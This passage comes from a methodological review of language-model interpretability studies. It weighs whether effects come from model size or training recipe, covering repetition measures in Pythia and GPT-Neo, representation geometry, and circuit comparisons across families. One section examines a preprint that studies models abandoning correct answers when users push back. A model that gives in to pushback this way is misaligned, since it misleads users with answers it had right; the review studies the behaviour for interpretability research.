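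The first comparison set Pythia 410M, which is a funnel, against GPT-Neo 2.7B, which is not. Vera Zúñiga abandoned it because GPT-Neo 2.7B is 6.6 times as large, which could have explained the contrast. He then chose a better pair in advance, Pythia 160M and GPT-Neo 125M, and committed to withdrawing the claim if they fell into the same class. Both models were trained on the Pile, and they differ in size by a factor of only 1.28, with the entire difference in the embeddings.

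Pythia 160M has a φ of 0.432 and GPT-Neo 125M has a φ of 0.052, so the claim held. The table also includes the other Pile-trained models. Within each of the two size groups, near 150M and 400M parameters, the largest model is at most 1.35 times the size of the smallest. Vera Zúñiga set these limits before measuring.

| Approximate size | Pythia | GPT-Neo | RWKV | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.802 | | | |
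| 125M to 169M | 0.432 | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 370M to 430M | 0.458 | | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1.0B to 1.3B | 0.365 | 0.000 | | |
| 2.7B | | 0.036 | | |

Three peers near 150M aren't funnels, so being small isn't enough to make a model a funnel. The ladders support this, since every Pythia model in the table is a funnel and no GPT-Neo model is. All of these models share a corpus, so the data can't fully explain the split. The difference between transformers and recurrent models can't fully explain it either, because GPT-Neo is a transformer but, like RWKV and Mamba, isn't a funnel.

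The choice of starting pairs doesn't explain the gap. With 96 starts, a 95% interval for 0.432 runs from about 0.34 to 0.53, and one for 0.052 from about 0.02 to 0.12. All 17 models also fell into the same classes with a second set of random starts.

### Stable classes, changing numbers

Size can affect φ even when a family keeps its class. Pythia's φ falls from 0.802 at 70M to 0.432 at 160M, but its class stays the same because both values are above 0.30. That drop of 0.37 is almost as large as the 0.38 gap between the matched peers. The small size mismatch between the peers can't explain their gap, because GPT-Neo 125M is the smaller model and has the lower φ, while in Pythia the smaller model has the higher φ.

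The Pythia ladder also ends close to the boundary, at 1.0B, where the interval for φ (about 0.28 to 0.46) includes 0.30. The Pythia family continues to 12B, and its 2.8B model would be a good match for GPT-Neo 2.7B. If φ kept falling, the two families might be in the same class at that size. Pythia's class has therefore been shown to be stable only from 70M to about 1B.

The difference between the families may also be narrower than the class names suggest. In six of the seven models in the two ladders, the most common endpoint is the newline. GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B reach it from 54% and 59% of starts, more often than Pythia 160M does (43%), but they don't stay there. At these sizes, most of the contrast comes from a single prediction, the token after two newlines. Vera Zúñiga proposes that φ is roughly the share of starts that reach the most common endpoint if that endpoint leads to itself,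 and roughly 0 if it doesn't.

A measure that depends so heavily on one prediction could change between training runs if two tokens are nearly tied for first place. Vera Zúñiga's seeds vary the starting pairs, so they don't test this, but existing models could. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) used ten training runs of Pythia 160M and five of a 117M GPT-2 model trained on OpenWebText. The study ran the Pythia models in 32-bit precision because of a known problem with the 16-bit format used in training, and a census that depends on the top-ranked token should probably do the same. The GPT-2 runs would also provide a peer close in size to GPT-Neo 125M but trained on different text.

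Pythia 410M trained on the deduplicated Pile is also a funnel, with a φ of 0.427 compared with 0.458. Vera Zúñiga doesn't treat this as a clean test of the corpus's role, because training included a second pass through the deduplicated data. He also tested a theory that repetition ends at "high-inflow" words, those that many other words tend to lead to. In 12 of the 13 models he could use, the endpoint looked like a high-inflow word. But when he compared each endpoint with 50 tokens of similar frequency, its inflow was above their average in only one model. Common words have high inflow anyway, so the frequency control serves the same purpose as the prompt-feature baseline for Kazei's probe.

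Vera Zúñiga notes that his census compares finished models, so it can't refute experiments that changed the training data and found that repetition changed. The training schedule, optimiser, data order and tokenizer all differ between families, and he doesn't claim to know which of them matters. Pythia is also the only family of funnels among his Pile-trained models, so he can't show that a similar split would appear with another corpus.

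φ is a narrow measure. In a companion paper, Vera Zúñiga let the model see more than two tokens, and φ fell to zero in four of six models by the time the window reached 16 tokens. Adding nine tokens of context before the start could also change a model's class. Nobody has shown how φ relates to repetition in ordinary generated text. The peer comparison is a sound test of whether size determines φ, but it doesn't explain why chatbots repeat themselves.

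### A third case?

In the simplest form of the test, a researcher finds something odd in a small model and checks it against several same-sized models trained on other data. Neither example quite does this, because Kazei's matched comparison involves only one other family and Vera Zúñiga's peer models share a corpus. There seems to be no published study of exactly this form.

*Spectral Archaeology* (2026) comes closest to a size-matched peer comparison. It describes a collapse in a measure of connectivity in Phi-3, a Microsoft model family, and examines other Phi models to check whether training on synthetic text explains it. Phi-1.5 (1.3B), Phi-2 (2.7B) and Phi-4 (14B) also learned from synthetic text and don't show the collapse, so synthetic text alone isn't enough to produce it. But these models differ from Phi-3 in both size and training data. Same-sized models from other developers would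 give a clearer test of whether Phi-3's size contributes to the collapse.

### Outcomes and conclusions

In the list-recall study by Ravulapalli and Chadha, size was the only clear predictor among models of at most 3B. The number of pairings rose with size to the power 0.82 (95% interval 0.70 to 1.21), so doubling the size multiplied the number of pairings by about 1.8. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, both size and training recipe seem to matter. It finds a direction in the activations for each of four kinds of user pushback and measures how similar the directions are. The least similar pair has a similarity of 0.51 in Llama 1B and 0.25 in Llama 8B, but between 0.67 and 0.87 in all five Qwen models.

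In the table, a peer "differs" only if the gap is larger than the noise and the size mismatch could explain.

| Size-matched peers | Ladder of the odd model's family | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one differs | Flat | Small size alone doesn't produce the result. Recipe matters more than size over the range measured, but the responsible ingredient is unknown. | Kazei, with two Qwen sizes; Vera Zúñiga, for classes |
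| At least one differs | Changes with size | Size and recipe both matter. The peer's ladder is needed to tell whether size has the same effect under both recipes. | Vera Zúñiga, for φ in Pythia |
| At least one differs | Not measured | The result doesn't hold for all models this small. Size may still matter within each family. | |
| The only one that differs is a pruned model | Any | A model this small can hold the structure. Whether it can learn it from scratch is unknown. | Kazei, if the signal came from the 8B parent |
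| None differs, and an equivalence test confirms it | Changes with size | Size is a good candidate, to the extent that the peers' recipes vary. | Ravulapalli and Chadha, tentatively and without the equivalence test |
| None differs, and an equivalence test confirms it | Flat | The structure is common at these sizes. If a larger model from another family differs, its recipe is the next thing to check. | |
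| The gap is within the noise, and there is no equivalence test | Any | No conclusion about recipe. The comparison needs more training runs or more test items. | |

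## Testing a claim that a structure appears only in larger models

Finding the structure in one small model refutes the claim that small models can't have it. Supporting the claim is harder, because the evidence is a failure to find the structure in small models, and a search can fail for reasons unrelated to size. Even a clear difference between small and large models may reveal little about the size at which the structure appears. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) argues that scale reorganises how models represent reasoning, but it compares only two sizes, 8B and 70B, too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

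The claim is more convincing if the structure also appears only in the larger models of a second family, trained from scratch with a different recipe. Failure to find the structure in the small models is stronger evidence that it is absent if the same method passes a positive control by finding something known to be present in them. The search also needs equal statistical power at every size, so that it has the same chance of detecting an effect of a given strength. Removing the structure should change the large models' behaviour, because researchers can often read information the model doesn't use from its activations.

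A structure can seem to appear only in larger models because a test has less statistical power to detect it in smaller ones. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) finds a link between the curvature of Pythia's representations and how well they predict brain activity. Within a given stage of training, the link is statistically detectable and consistent only in larger models such as Pythia 1B. The study attributes this to a better signal-to-noise ratio in the larger models, so the link may also exist in smaller ones. It leaves tests on other architectures to future work.

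### A direction for giving in to pushback

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a November 2026 preprint by the independent researchers Aamir and Bin Adil, attempts most of these checks. It looks for a direction in a model's activations that marks the model giving up a correct answer when the user objects. The pair had earlier found no usable direction in two models of 1B to 1.5B parameters, so before collecting data they registered a plan for testing larger ones.

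The experiment used a pool of 568 trivia questions and eight instruction-tuned models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters. After the model answered, the user pushed back in one of four ways, each with five wordings: plain doubt, an appeal to an expert, an expression of distress, or an appeal to what other people think. If the model's first answer was right, the result counted as a flip when it then committed to a wrong answer and a hold when it kept its answer.

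Aamir and Bin Adil computed the direction using only questions that produced both flips and holds. For each question, they took the average activations before a flip and subtracted the average before a hold. The direction is the average of these differences over questions. Projecting the activations from another episode onto it gives a score. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flip scores higher than a randomly chosen hold, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two flips score 5 and 2 and two holds score 3 and 1, the flip scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

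They scored each question with a direction fitted on the other questions. Under the plan, a direction counted as usable if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and exceeded a chance threshold, which they estimated by shuffling the outcomes within each question 20 times.

| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC at best layer | Chance threshold | Usable? | Odds ratio, distress to plain doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
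| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | No | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | No | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | No | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | Yes | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | Yes | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | No | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | No | 1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | Yes | 2.37 |

At the cutoff of 0.70, every model from 7B up passes and no smaller model does. But seven of the eight models exceed their chance threshold, so a weak signal is present at almost every size. The claim is therefore about the size at which the signal becomes strong enough to pass, and that depends on the cutoff. At 0.65, Llama 3B would pass too, and at 0.75 only Qwen 7B would. Registering the cutoff in advance prevented it from being chosen to suit the results, but it doesn't make 0.70 a natural boundary.

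The preprint gives no confidence intervals for the AUROCs. Treating episodes as independent gives a rough standard error of 0.03 to 0.04 for every model except Qwen 0.5B. Qwen's rise of 0.161 between 3B and 7B is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. Llama's rise of 0.055 between 3B and 8B could easily be noise. Qwen 14B and Llama 8B are also too close to the bar for anyone to be confident that their true AUROCs are above it.

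Choosing the best layer doesn't explain Qwen's jump, because the 7B model has fewer layers to choose from (28) than the 3B (36). It may contribute to Llama's climb, since the three Llama models have 16, 28 and 32 layers.

Statistical power varies with size because larger Qwen models flip less often, which leaves fewer flips to learn from. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest this as a possible reason why the 14B model scores below the 7B. However, the 14B model's sample is as large as the 1.5B model's, and the 14B and 7B scores differ by 0.088, which is less than two standard errors. Fitting every direction on the same number of questions would be a simple improvement. The 0.5B model has too few questions to support any conclusion about models of its size.

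The positive control used the same method to separate episodes with pushback from episodes without it. The AUROC was 1.000 in all eight models, which rules out a broken pipeline. But this control is very easy because the difference is in the text, so the method would score perfectly even if it were moderately less sensitive in the small models. A better test would use a subtler signal, one that the method detects with an AUROC of about 0.75 in the large models.

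The Llama family adds less evidence than three independent models would, because Meta pruned the 1B and 3B models from the 8B. The Llama evidence for a threshold therefore rests on the 8B alone, which exceeds the cutoff by 0.010. Qwen's scores also stay flat up to 3B and then jump, while Llama's rise gradually. Aamir and Bin Adil accept that the jump is specific to Qwen, and claim only that a usable direction appears between 3B and 7B or 8B.

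### What the direction may be detecting

Each question had one episode per type of pushback, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types. If plain doubt flips a model more often than distress does, a direction that only distinguishes doubtful users from distressed ones would score above 0.5, even if it didn't represent giving in at all.

The odds ratio in the table measures how unevenly the two types of pushback cause flips. It is the number of questions on which only distress caused a flip, divided by the number on which only plain doubt did. The three models that pass are among the four whose ratios are proportionally furthest from 1. Without the 0.5B model, the rank correlation between this distance and the AUROC is 0.86. Qwen 1.5B is an exception, with a ratio far from 1 and a low AUROC. Seven models, three of them related, are also weak evidence. Still,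 the difference between types of pushback could be part of what grows with size.

Aamir and Bin Adil recognised the problem and found signs of it. Attention heads in the first layer have done too little processing to represent a coming capitulation, yet 57% of them in Qwen 7B exceeded their own chance thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third of the network. To check, they computed a separate direction for each type of pushback. All of these partly aligned with the main direction, with cosine similarities of 0.28 to 0.81 (where 1 means identical). This is some reassurance, but the two analyses share episodes, so some agreement is expected anyway. A more direct check would be to predict flips from the type of pushback alone, then measure how much adding the activations improves the prediction, as Kazei did with prompt features.

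### Removing the direction

For the causal test, they removed the direction from the activations at every layer, then repeated the pushback on questions they hadn't used to fit the direction.

| Model | AUROC | Change in flip rate, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

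Removing the direction from Qwen 7B lowered the flip rate from 17.8% to 13.0%, so the direction seems to contribute to giving in, though nearly three quarters of the flips remained. Removing it from Llama 8B had no detectable effect, and the interval excludes a reduction as large as Qwen 7B's.

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the further a direction exceeds the threshold, the more it matters causally. They have only three directions to compare, and the estimates don't quite fit that conclusion, since the direction that failed has a larger estimated effect than the one that barely passed. The intervals for the two Qwen models also overlap. Treating them as independent gives a difference of 2.7 points, with an interval from about −2.6 to 8.1, so the test doesn't show that the causal effect grows with size. The evidence for a difference between families is clearer, as Qwen 7B and Llama 8B differ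 by 6.2 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 11.1.

Qwen 14B would be the obvious next model to test. The registered plan required this test, but the researchers deferred it under a spending limit also set in the plan. Removing a random direction from Qwen 7B would also help, because the existing control removes a failed direction from a different, smaller model.

### Measurement choices that can create a threshold

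The preprint describes five hazards, and several could produce a false size effect. One is numerical precision, if it differs between model sizes as it did in CausalGym. Running the same model in either of two 16-bit formats instead of 32-bit changed 10 to 12% of the episode labels. If the labels change equally in both directions, the average flip rate may barely change, but a different set of questions will have both outcomes. Aamir and Bin Adil used 32 bits throughout, which is partly why their largest model is 14B.

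The software used for the causal test sent Llama 8B into repetitive loops in 13% of episodes, compared with under 1% with the software used for ordinary generation. Both arms of the test had the same number of loops, so the comparison between them is fair, but the model was not behaving normally. Qwen 7B showed no such effect.

A model can also respond to pushback without committing to any answer. Counting these cases as flips moves Qwen 1.5B's odds ratio from 0.41 to 1.47, which reverses the comparison between distress and plain doubt. Their frequency depends heavily on wording, rising from 0.9% of responses to the original sentences to 25 to 30% for three of the four rewordings, which had dropped an explicit request to reconsider. For instance, a model told that its friends disagree may reply that it has no friends. Depending on the model, 50 to 99% of the responses that appeared to withdraw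 an answer were objections of this kind.

The choice of chance threshold most directly affected a conclusion about size. Aamir and Bin Adil also searched every attention head, using two thresholds. The first was the mean plus two standard deviations of a head's own shuffled scores, and the second came from the highest shuffled score across all heads. Under the registered rule, which required passing both, Qwen 3B passed and all three larger models failed. The first threshold was too strict for some heads because extreme values among their shuffled scores inflated the standard deviation. Qwen 7B's best head scored 0.840 but needed 0.924 to pass this threshold. With only the second threshold, the three larger models pass, and Qwen 3B passes by 0.006.

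Grading errors could also vary with size. A language model graded the answers. Its grades matched one researcher's on 81% of 200 episodes, but all 200 came from Qwen 1.5B and Llama 1B, so its accuracy on the larger models' answers is unknown.

### A divide within Pythia

Pythia avoids the problem of mixed training histories. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026), Weilun Xu reported a divide between small and large Pythia models. Xu's measure uses the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. It tests whether distances between a layer's activations align better with the directions the unembedding reads than with random sets of directions of the same size.

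All seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B, showed this alignment at some layer. In models up to 1,024 dimensions wide, the late layers gradually lost it during training, even as prediction improved. Models at least 2,048 wide kept it. A few dominant directions seemed to hide the alignment in the narrower models, because removing them restored it. The narrower models therefore still have the underlying structure, but differ from the wider ones in what dominates their activations.

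In Pythia, the divide falls between the 410M and 1B models. The 1B model is twice as wide but has fewer layers. Depth is an unlikely explanation, because the 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers but fall on opposite sides of the divide. The 1B and 1.4B models also fall on the same side despite having different numbers of layers.

Batch size is harder to rule out. Pythia's batches are unusually large only for its models under 1B parameters, and the divide falls close to that size. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that batch size influences the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses substantially. Xu's measure also depends on the unembedding matrix. The divide could therefore reflect how well the batch size suits each model, and retraining Pythia 410M with smaller batches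 would test this.

Xu also included three models from other families, but testing the divide requires models on both sides of it trained with another recipe. The Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B base models would be a good pair because their widths are 1,024 and 2,048, but they have the same number of layers and the same number and size of attention heads.

In November 2026, Xu replaced the preprint with a rewritten version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. Its abstract no longer mentions a divide between models by size. The new version examines the effect of small changes to the final activations that barely move the logits. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between "cup" and "glass", and a change raises one logit by ε and lowers the other by ε. The total squared movement is only 2ε², but it can change which word the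 model predicts. The same movement between two very unlikely tokens would hardly affect the prediction.

Xu changed the activations along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. This held in all seven Pythia models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 base models, so the effect appears under three training recipes, with no sign that it requires a large model.

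Size does seem to affect one detail, how much activations vary along these directions. In eight of the ten models, they vary 2.8 to 5.6 times as much as along random directions, measured in squared length. In the other two, Pythia 70M and 160M, the factors are 0.92 and 0.96. All three models from outside Pythia have at least 1.7B parameters, so we can't tell whether the low factors are typical of small models or only of small Pythias.

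The rewrite weakens the earlier version's premise that distances between activations capture what matters, because it shows that activations close to each other can produce very different predictions. It doesn't refute the May result, since it studies the final activations and the earlier version measured alignment in intermediate layers. For now, the divide is best treated as an unreplicated observation about Pythia.

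### Thresholds that move or disappear

A study can also seem to find a threshold if its largest model is too small. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the directions that a probe may use, one based on the model's gradients and one on average activations. In Pythia 1B and 1.4B, the gradient-based method falls behind the activation-based one as training proceeds, with rank correlations of about −0.9. In the 160M and 410M models, the trend is in the same direction, but even a probe with access to all the activations is near chance, so there is little to compare. A study ending at 1.4B might have concluded that the pattern emerges at 1B, but at 6.9B the correlation is +0.36 and not significant.

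Other size effects are gradual. Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, trained small transformers to translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning. They kept the number of layers fixed and used widths of 64, 128 and 256, with ten seeds each, so their comparison isolates width better than Pythia's does. They divided the range of each activation dimension into N equal bins and computed

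information = average over dimensions of [−Σ pₙ log pₙ] / log N,

where pₙ is the share of activations in bin n. The result is 1 if activations spread evenly over the bins and 0 if they all fall into one. It declined slowly late in training, and the larger models ended up with lower values, which Conklin and Smith describe as greater compression.

Because the bins stretch from the lowest value to the highest, a single extreme value can make a dimension look compressed. If eight values are spread evenly over four bins, the score is 1. Adding a ninth value ten times as far out as the highest puts the original eight into one bin, and the score falls to 0.25. This matters when comparing sizes because researchers once thought that activation outliers, values far larger than the rest, appeared at about 6.7B parameters. In *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin (2025) introduced a different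 entropy estimator, extended the analysis to language models of up to 12B parameters, and again reported that size affects representational structure.

The stage of training can complicate any of these comparisons. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found the same sequence of three geometric phases under two training recipes, in OLMo models from 1B to 7B and Pythia models from 160M to 12B. But the geometry doesn't change steadily in one direction, so two models that reach a phase at different times could look different at one checkpoint and similar at another. Comparing models throughout training helps distinguish a structure that small models lack from one that they form later or lose earlier.

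The effect of size can also change with the training recipe. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. In Qwen2.5's general base models, whether larger models are more or less tree-like depends on the kind of text. In the versions specialised for mathematics, the 7B model is less tree-like than the smaller one on every kind of text tested. The effect of size is weak when averaged over texts and recipes.

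Repeating a size trend on new text is a weaker test than repeating it on models trained with a different recipe. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) finds that sampled word completions become more like human ones as Pythia models grow, and it repeats a size trend on five narratives that it hadn't used before. This makes the trend less likely to depend on the original texts, but it could still depend on the Pythia recipe. The paper tests a related result beyond Pythia. Using Pythia models, it fits a link between prediction error and how close the models' completions are in meaning to human ones, then applies that link, without refitting, to five OLMo checkpoints and five models from other families. Researchers could test a proposed size threshold in a similar way by fixing its location using one model ladder and then measuring models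 on both sides of it in another.

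## Comparing circuits across families: what the comparison can attribute

Researchers also compare how models carry out a particular task. A circuit is the smallest part of a model that can reproduce the model's behaviour on that task, usually a set of attention heads, feed-forward networks and the connections between them. An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head passes on.

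To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it. They replace its output with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its output on a different prompt, and measure how much worse the model does. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the kind of ablation reversed the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

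The most studied example is the indirect-object task. The prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The usual score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

### One algorithm across Pythia sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. They used four simple tasks, including the indirect-object task and completing a range of years with a later year. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

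The algorithm found on the indirect-object task has three steps. First, some heads detect that a name, such as "John", has already appeared. These include induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. Next, S-inhibition heads direct attention away from the repeated name. Finally, name-mover heads copy the remaining name, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated one less likely. All three steps mattered in every model from 160M to 2.8B parameters. The differences between models were small; for example, the 160M model lacked one type of repetition-detecting head. Individual heads gained and lost these roles during training, but the algorithm stayed the same.

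Circuits in larger models tended to have more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72 for both the indirect object task and the subject-verb agreement task, 0.9 for the year task and 0.6 for the pronoun task. With six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the year task gives clear evidence by itself. Pythia 160M has 144 attention heads and Pythia 2.8B has 1,024, so a circuit can gain heads and still become a smaller share of the model.

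All these models share a recipe, and Tigges and colleagues say that they can't tell whether the results extend to other families.

### Testing for a shared algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without having to describe it. They first make a variant of each model by ablating heads that the task doesn't need, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. After many comparisons in both directions,

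congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|,

where p is the share of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer. If the other model is closer half the time, p is 0.5 and congruity is 1. If the variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

The congruity measure was checked on small transformers, each built to use one of six known algorithms for deciding whether a list is a permutation. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between models that sort the list using different algorithms, and 0.01 between models that sort and models that count.

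On the indirect-object task, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between them. The families overlap in size, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. Two cross-family pairs were unexplained exceptions, with higher congruity between Pythia 160M and GPT-2 medium and between Pythia 410M and GPT-2 small. Similar size doesn't account for them, because each Pythia model is closer in size to the other GPT-2 model.

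This result agrees with the earlier finding about Pythia but isn't independent of it. Sun and Toneva chose these families because earlier studies, including the one by Tigges and colleagues, had found different circuits in them, and they used those circuits to decide which heads to ablate. Models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer may also have similar activations for reasons unrelated to their algorithm. The result therefore supports a difference between families, but not any particular explanation for it.

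### The claim about grouped-query attention

The preprint *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models and concludes that attention type predicts how concentrated a circuit is more reliably than parameter count does. In Pythia, every attention head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head to save memory. Each key-value head serves six query heads in the 1.5B model and seven in the 0.5B and 7B models.

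For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads and ablated them one by one, counting how many he had to remove before the model lost 80% of its performance. A low count means the task depends on few heads. He used the indirect-object task, an induction task with random tokens, and short factual prompts. He ran the factual test twice, once on the facts each model knew and once on the facts all three models in its family knew.

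| Heads ablated for 80% damage | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts its family shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | Over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen's counts are lower on every task at every size. At about 1.5B parameters, the families differ by 22 to 6 on induction and 50 to 1 on shared facts. If the counts are comparable, this is good evidence that something other than size matters.

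Size may still matter. On the facts each model knows, Pythia's head count falls from 135 to 4 as size increases, and at the largest size the two families are only three heads apart. Larger models also know harder facts, so size may not be the only reason for the fall. The count for Pythia 6.9B changes from 4 to 93 depending on which facts are used, a bigger change than most of the gaps between families. Qwen can't show a similar fall because its counts are already at the minimum of 1.

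The "shared" facts also differ between families. Pythia's set contains 84 facts, because it is limited to those the 160M model gets right, while Qwen's contains 230. The prompts differ too, since Pythia completed ordinary sentences and Qwen received a question-and-answer format. The comparison of 50 with 1 therefore uses different sets of facts and different prompt formats. The indirect-object and induction tests avoid this problem because they used the same kinds of input for both families.

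### What counts as one head

The counts also use different units. Venkatesh explains that ablating a key-value head disrupts every query head that shares it. One ablation in Qwen2.5 1.5B therefore affects six of the 12 query heads in a layer, while one ablation in Pythia 1.4B affects one of 16. In his ranking for indirect objects, the top five heads in each Qwen model all belong to a single group, as we would expect if ablating any of them removes the same shared values.

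The table converts the Qwen2.5 1.5B counts to query heads, assuming that each ablation affects a whole group.

| Task | Pythia 1.4B, heads | Qwen2.5 1.5B, ablations | Qwen2.5 1.5B, query heads affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Induction | 22 | 6 | 6 to 36 |
| Facts the family shares | 50 | 1 | 6 |

The range for induction depends on whether the six ablations fall in one group or six. Counted this way, Qwen needs more heads than Pythia for indirect objects, and either could need more for induction. Only the factual gap clearly remains, and that comparison involves different facts and prompts.

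Venkatesh could reply that the shared key-value head is the bottleneck, so counting it once is correct. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the fewest parts whose removal disables a behaviour. But then grouped-query attention lowers the count partly by definition, whatever the model has learned. To separate the effect of this definition from what the model has learned, a researcher could, without any training, ablate Pythia's heads in groups of six from the same layer or ablate the output of one query head at a time in Qwen.

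The size trend within Pythia also depends on whether the induction circuit is measured by its number of heads or its share of all heads. Venkatesh reports that the circuit becomes more distributed with size, citing an increase from 22 to 28 heads, but its share of all heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%.

### Damage at the first layer

In Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, the most important heads for indirect objects and for facts are both in layer 0, and in each model they belong to the same key-value group. Layer 0 does the first processing of every prompt, so ablating this group may impair the model's processing of text in general. That would also explain why the same head ranks first whichever facts Venkatesh uses, a result he interprets as a sign of a stable circuit.

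His control for indirect objects was to ablate a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. A better control would be to ablate another group in layer 0 and check whether the model can still predict ordinary text.

### Figures that disagree

Several statements in the preprint conflict with its tables. Venkatesh writes that Qwen2.5 0.5B needs eight ablations for factual recall while the 1.5B model needs only one, and he calls this change a "phase transition". But the table lists one ablation for all three sizes, as does another sentence in the same paragraph.

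Another result makes a count of eight heads seem more likely. Ablating layers 0 and 4 together in the 0.5B model left 12.7% accuracy. The other figures imply a starting accuracy of about 54%, so this would be 77% damage. It would be odd if ablating one head in layer 4 did more damage than ablating both layers. If the correct count is one, the number of heads shows no transition, and the remaining evidence for one is that the most important head moves from layer 4 to layer 0. Either way, two sizes are too few to show that the change is sudden.

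Venkatesh also gives Pythia's range over all three tasks as 4 to 135, although its indirect-object counts are 2, 3 and 5. He attributes a 97.2% loss of factual accuracy in Qwen2.5 1.5B to ablating one key-value head, but his table lists that loss for ablating all of layer 0, which removes twice as many heads. He finds no working induction heads in Pythia 160M, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that this model's indirect-object circuit relies on them. These conflicts don't refute the main claim, but someone should rerun the analysis before relying on the exact counts.

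### Other explanations for the gap

Even if the counts were comparable, grouped-query attention would be only one possible explanation for a difference between them. The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and number of training tokens, and Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward network in parallel.

Training data is a plausible alternative explanation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that changing the training data of a 14M-parameter model strengthened or weakened its induction heads. Some heads were more sensitive than others.

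The layer-0 result could also be specific to Qwen. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, corrupted the subject of a factual prompt, then restored one component at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The early feed-forward networks mattered most in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, while early attention mattered most in Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

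Llama 3.2 1B also uses grouped-query attention, so that alone isn't enough to make a model rely on early attention for facts. But its groups contain only four query heads, and larger groups might have a stronger effect. Choe and colleagues found the strongest effect in Qwen's fourth layer, so they may not be measuring the same thing as Venkatesh. An easy next step would be to apply Venkatesh's procedure to Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained from scratch.

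Other studies also credit architecture. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model with multi-head latent attention, in which all the heads in a layer compute their keys and values from one compressed representation. All five of the model's induction heads are in the same layer, whereas earlier work found induction heads spread over several layers in ordinary transformers. The paper hypothesizes that the shared representation causes this difference.

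Venkatesh accepts much of this in his limitations section. He writes that he can't fully separate architecture from training, and that doing so would take matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. He still considers grouped-query attention the most parsimonious explanation. Parsimony is a weak argument when the other differences are known to exist, and he is more confident in his title and conclusion than this concession allows.

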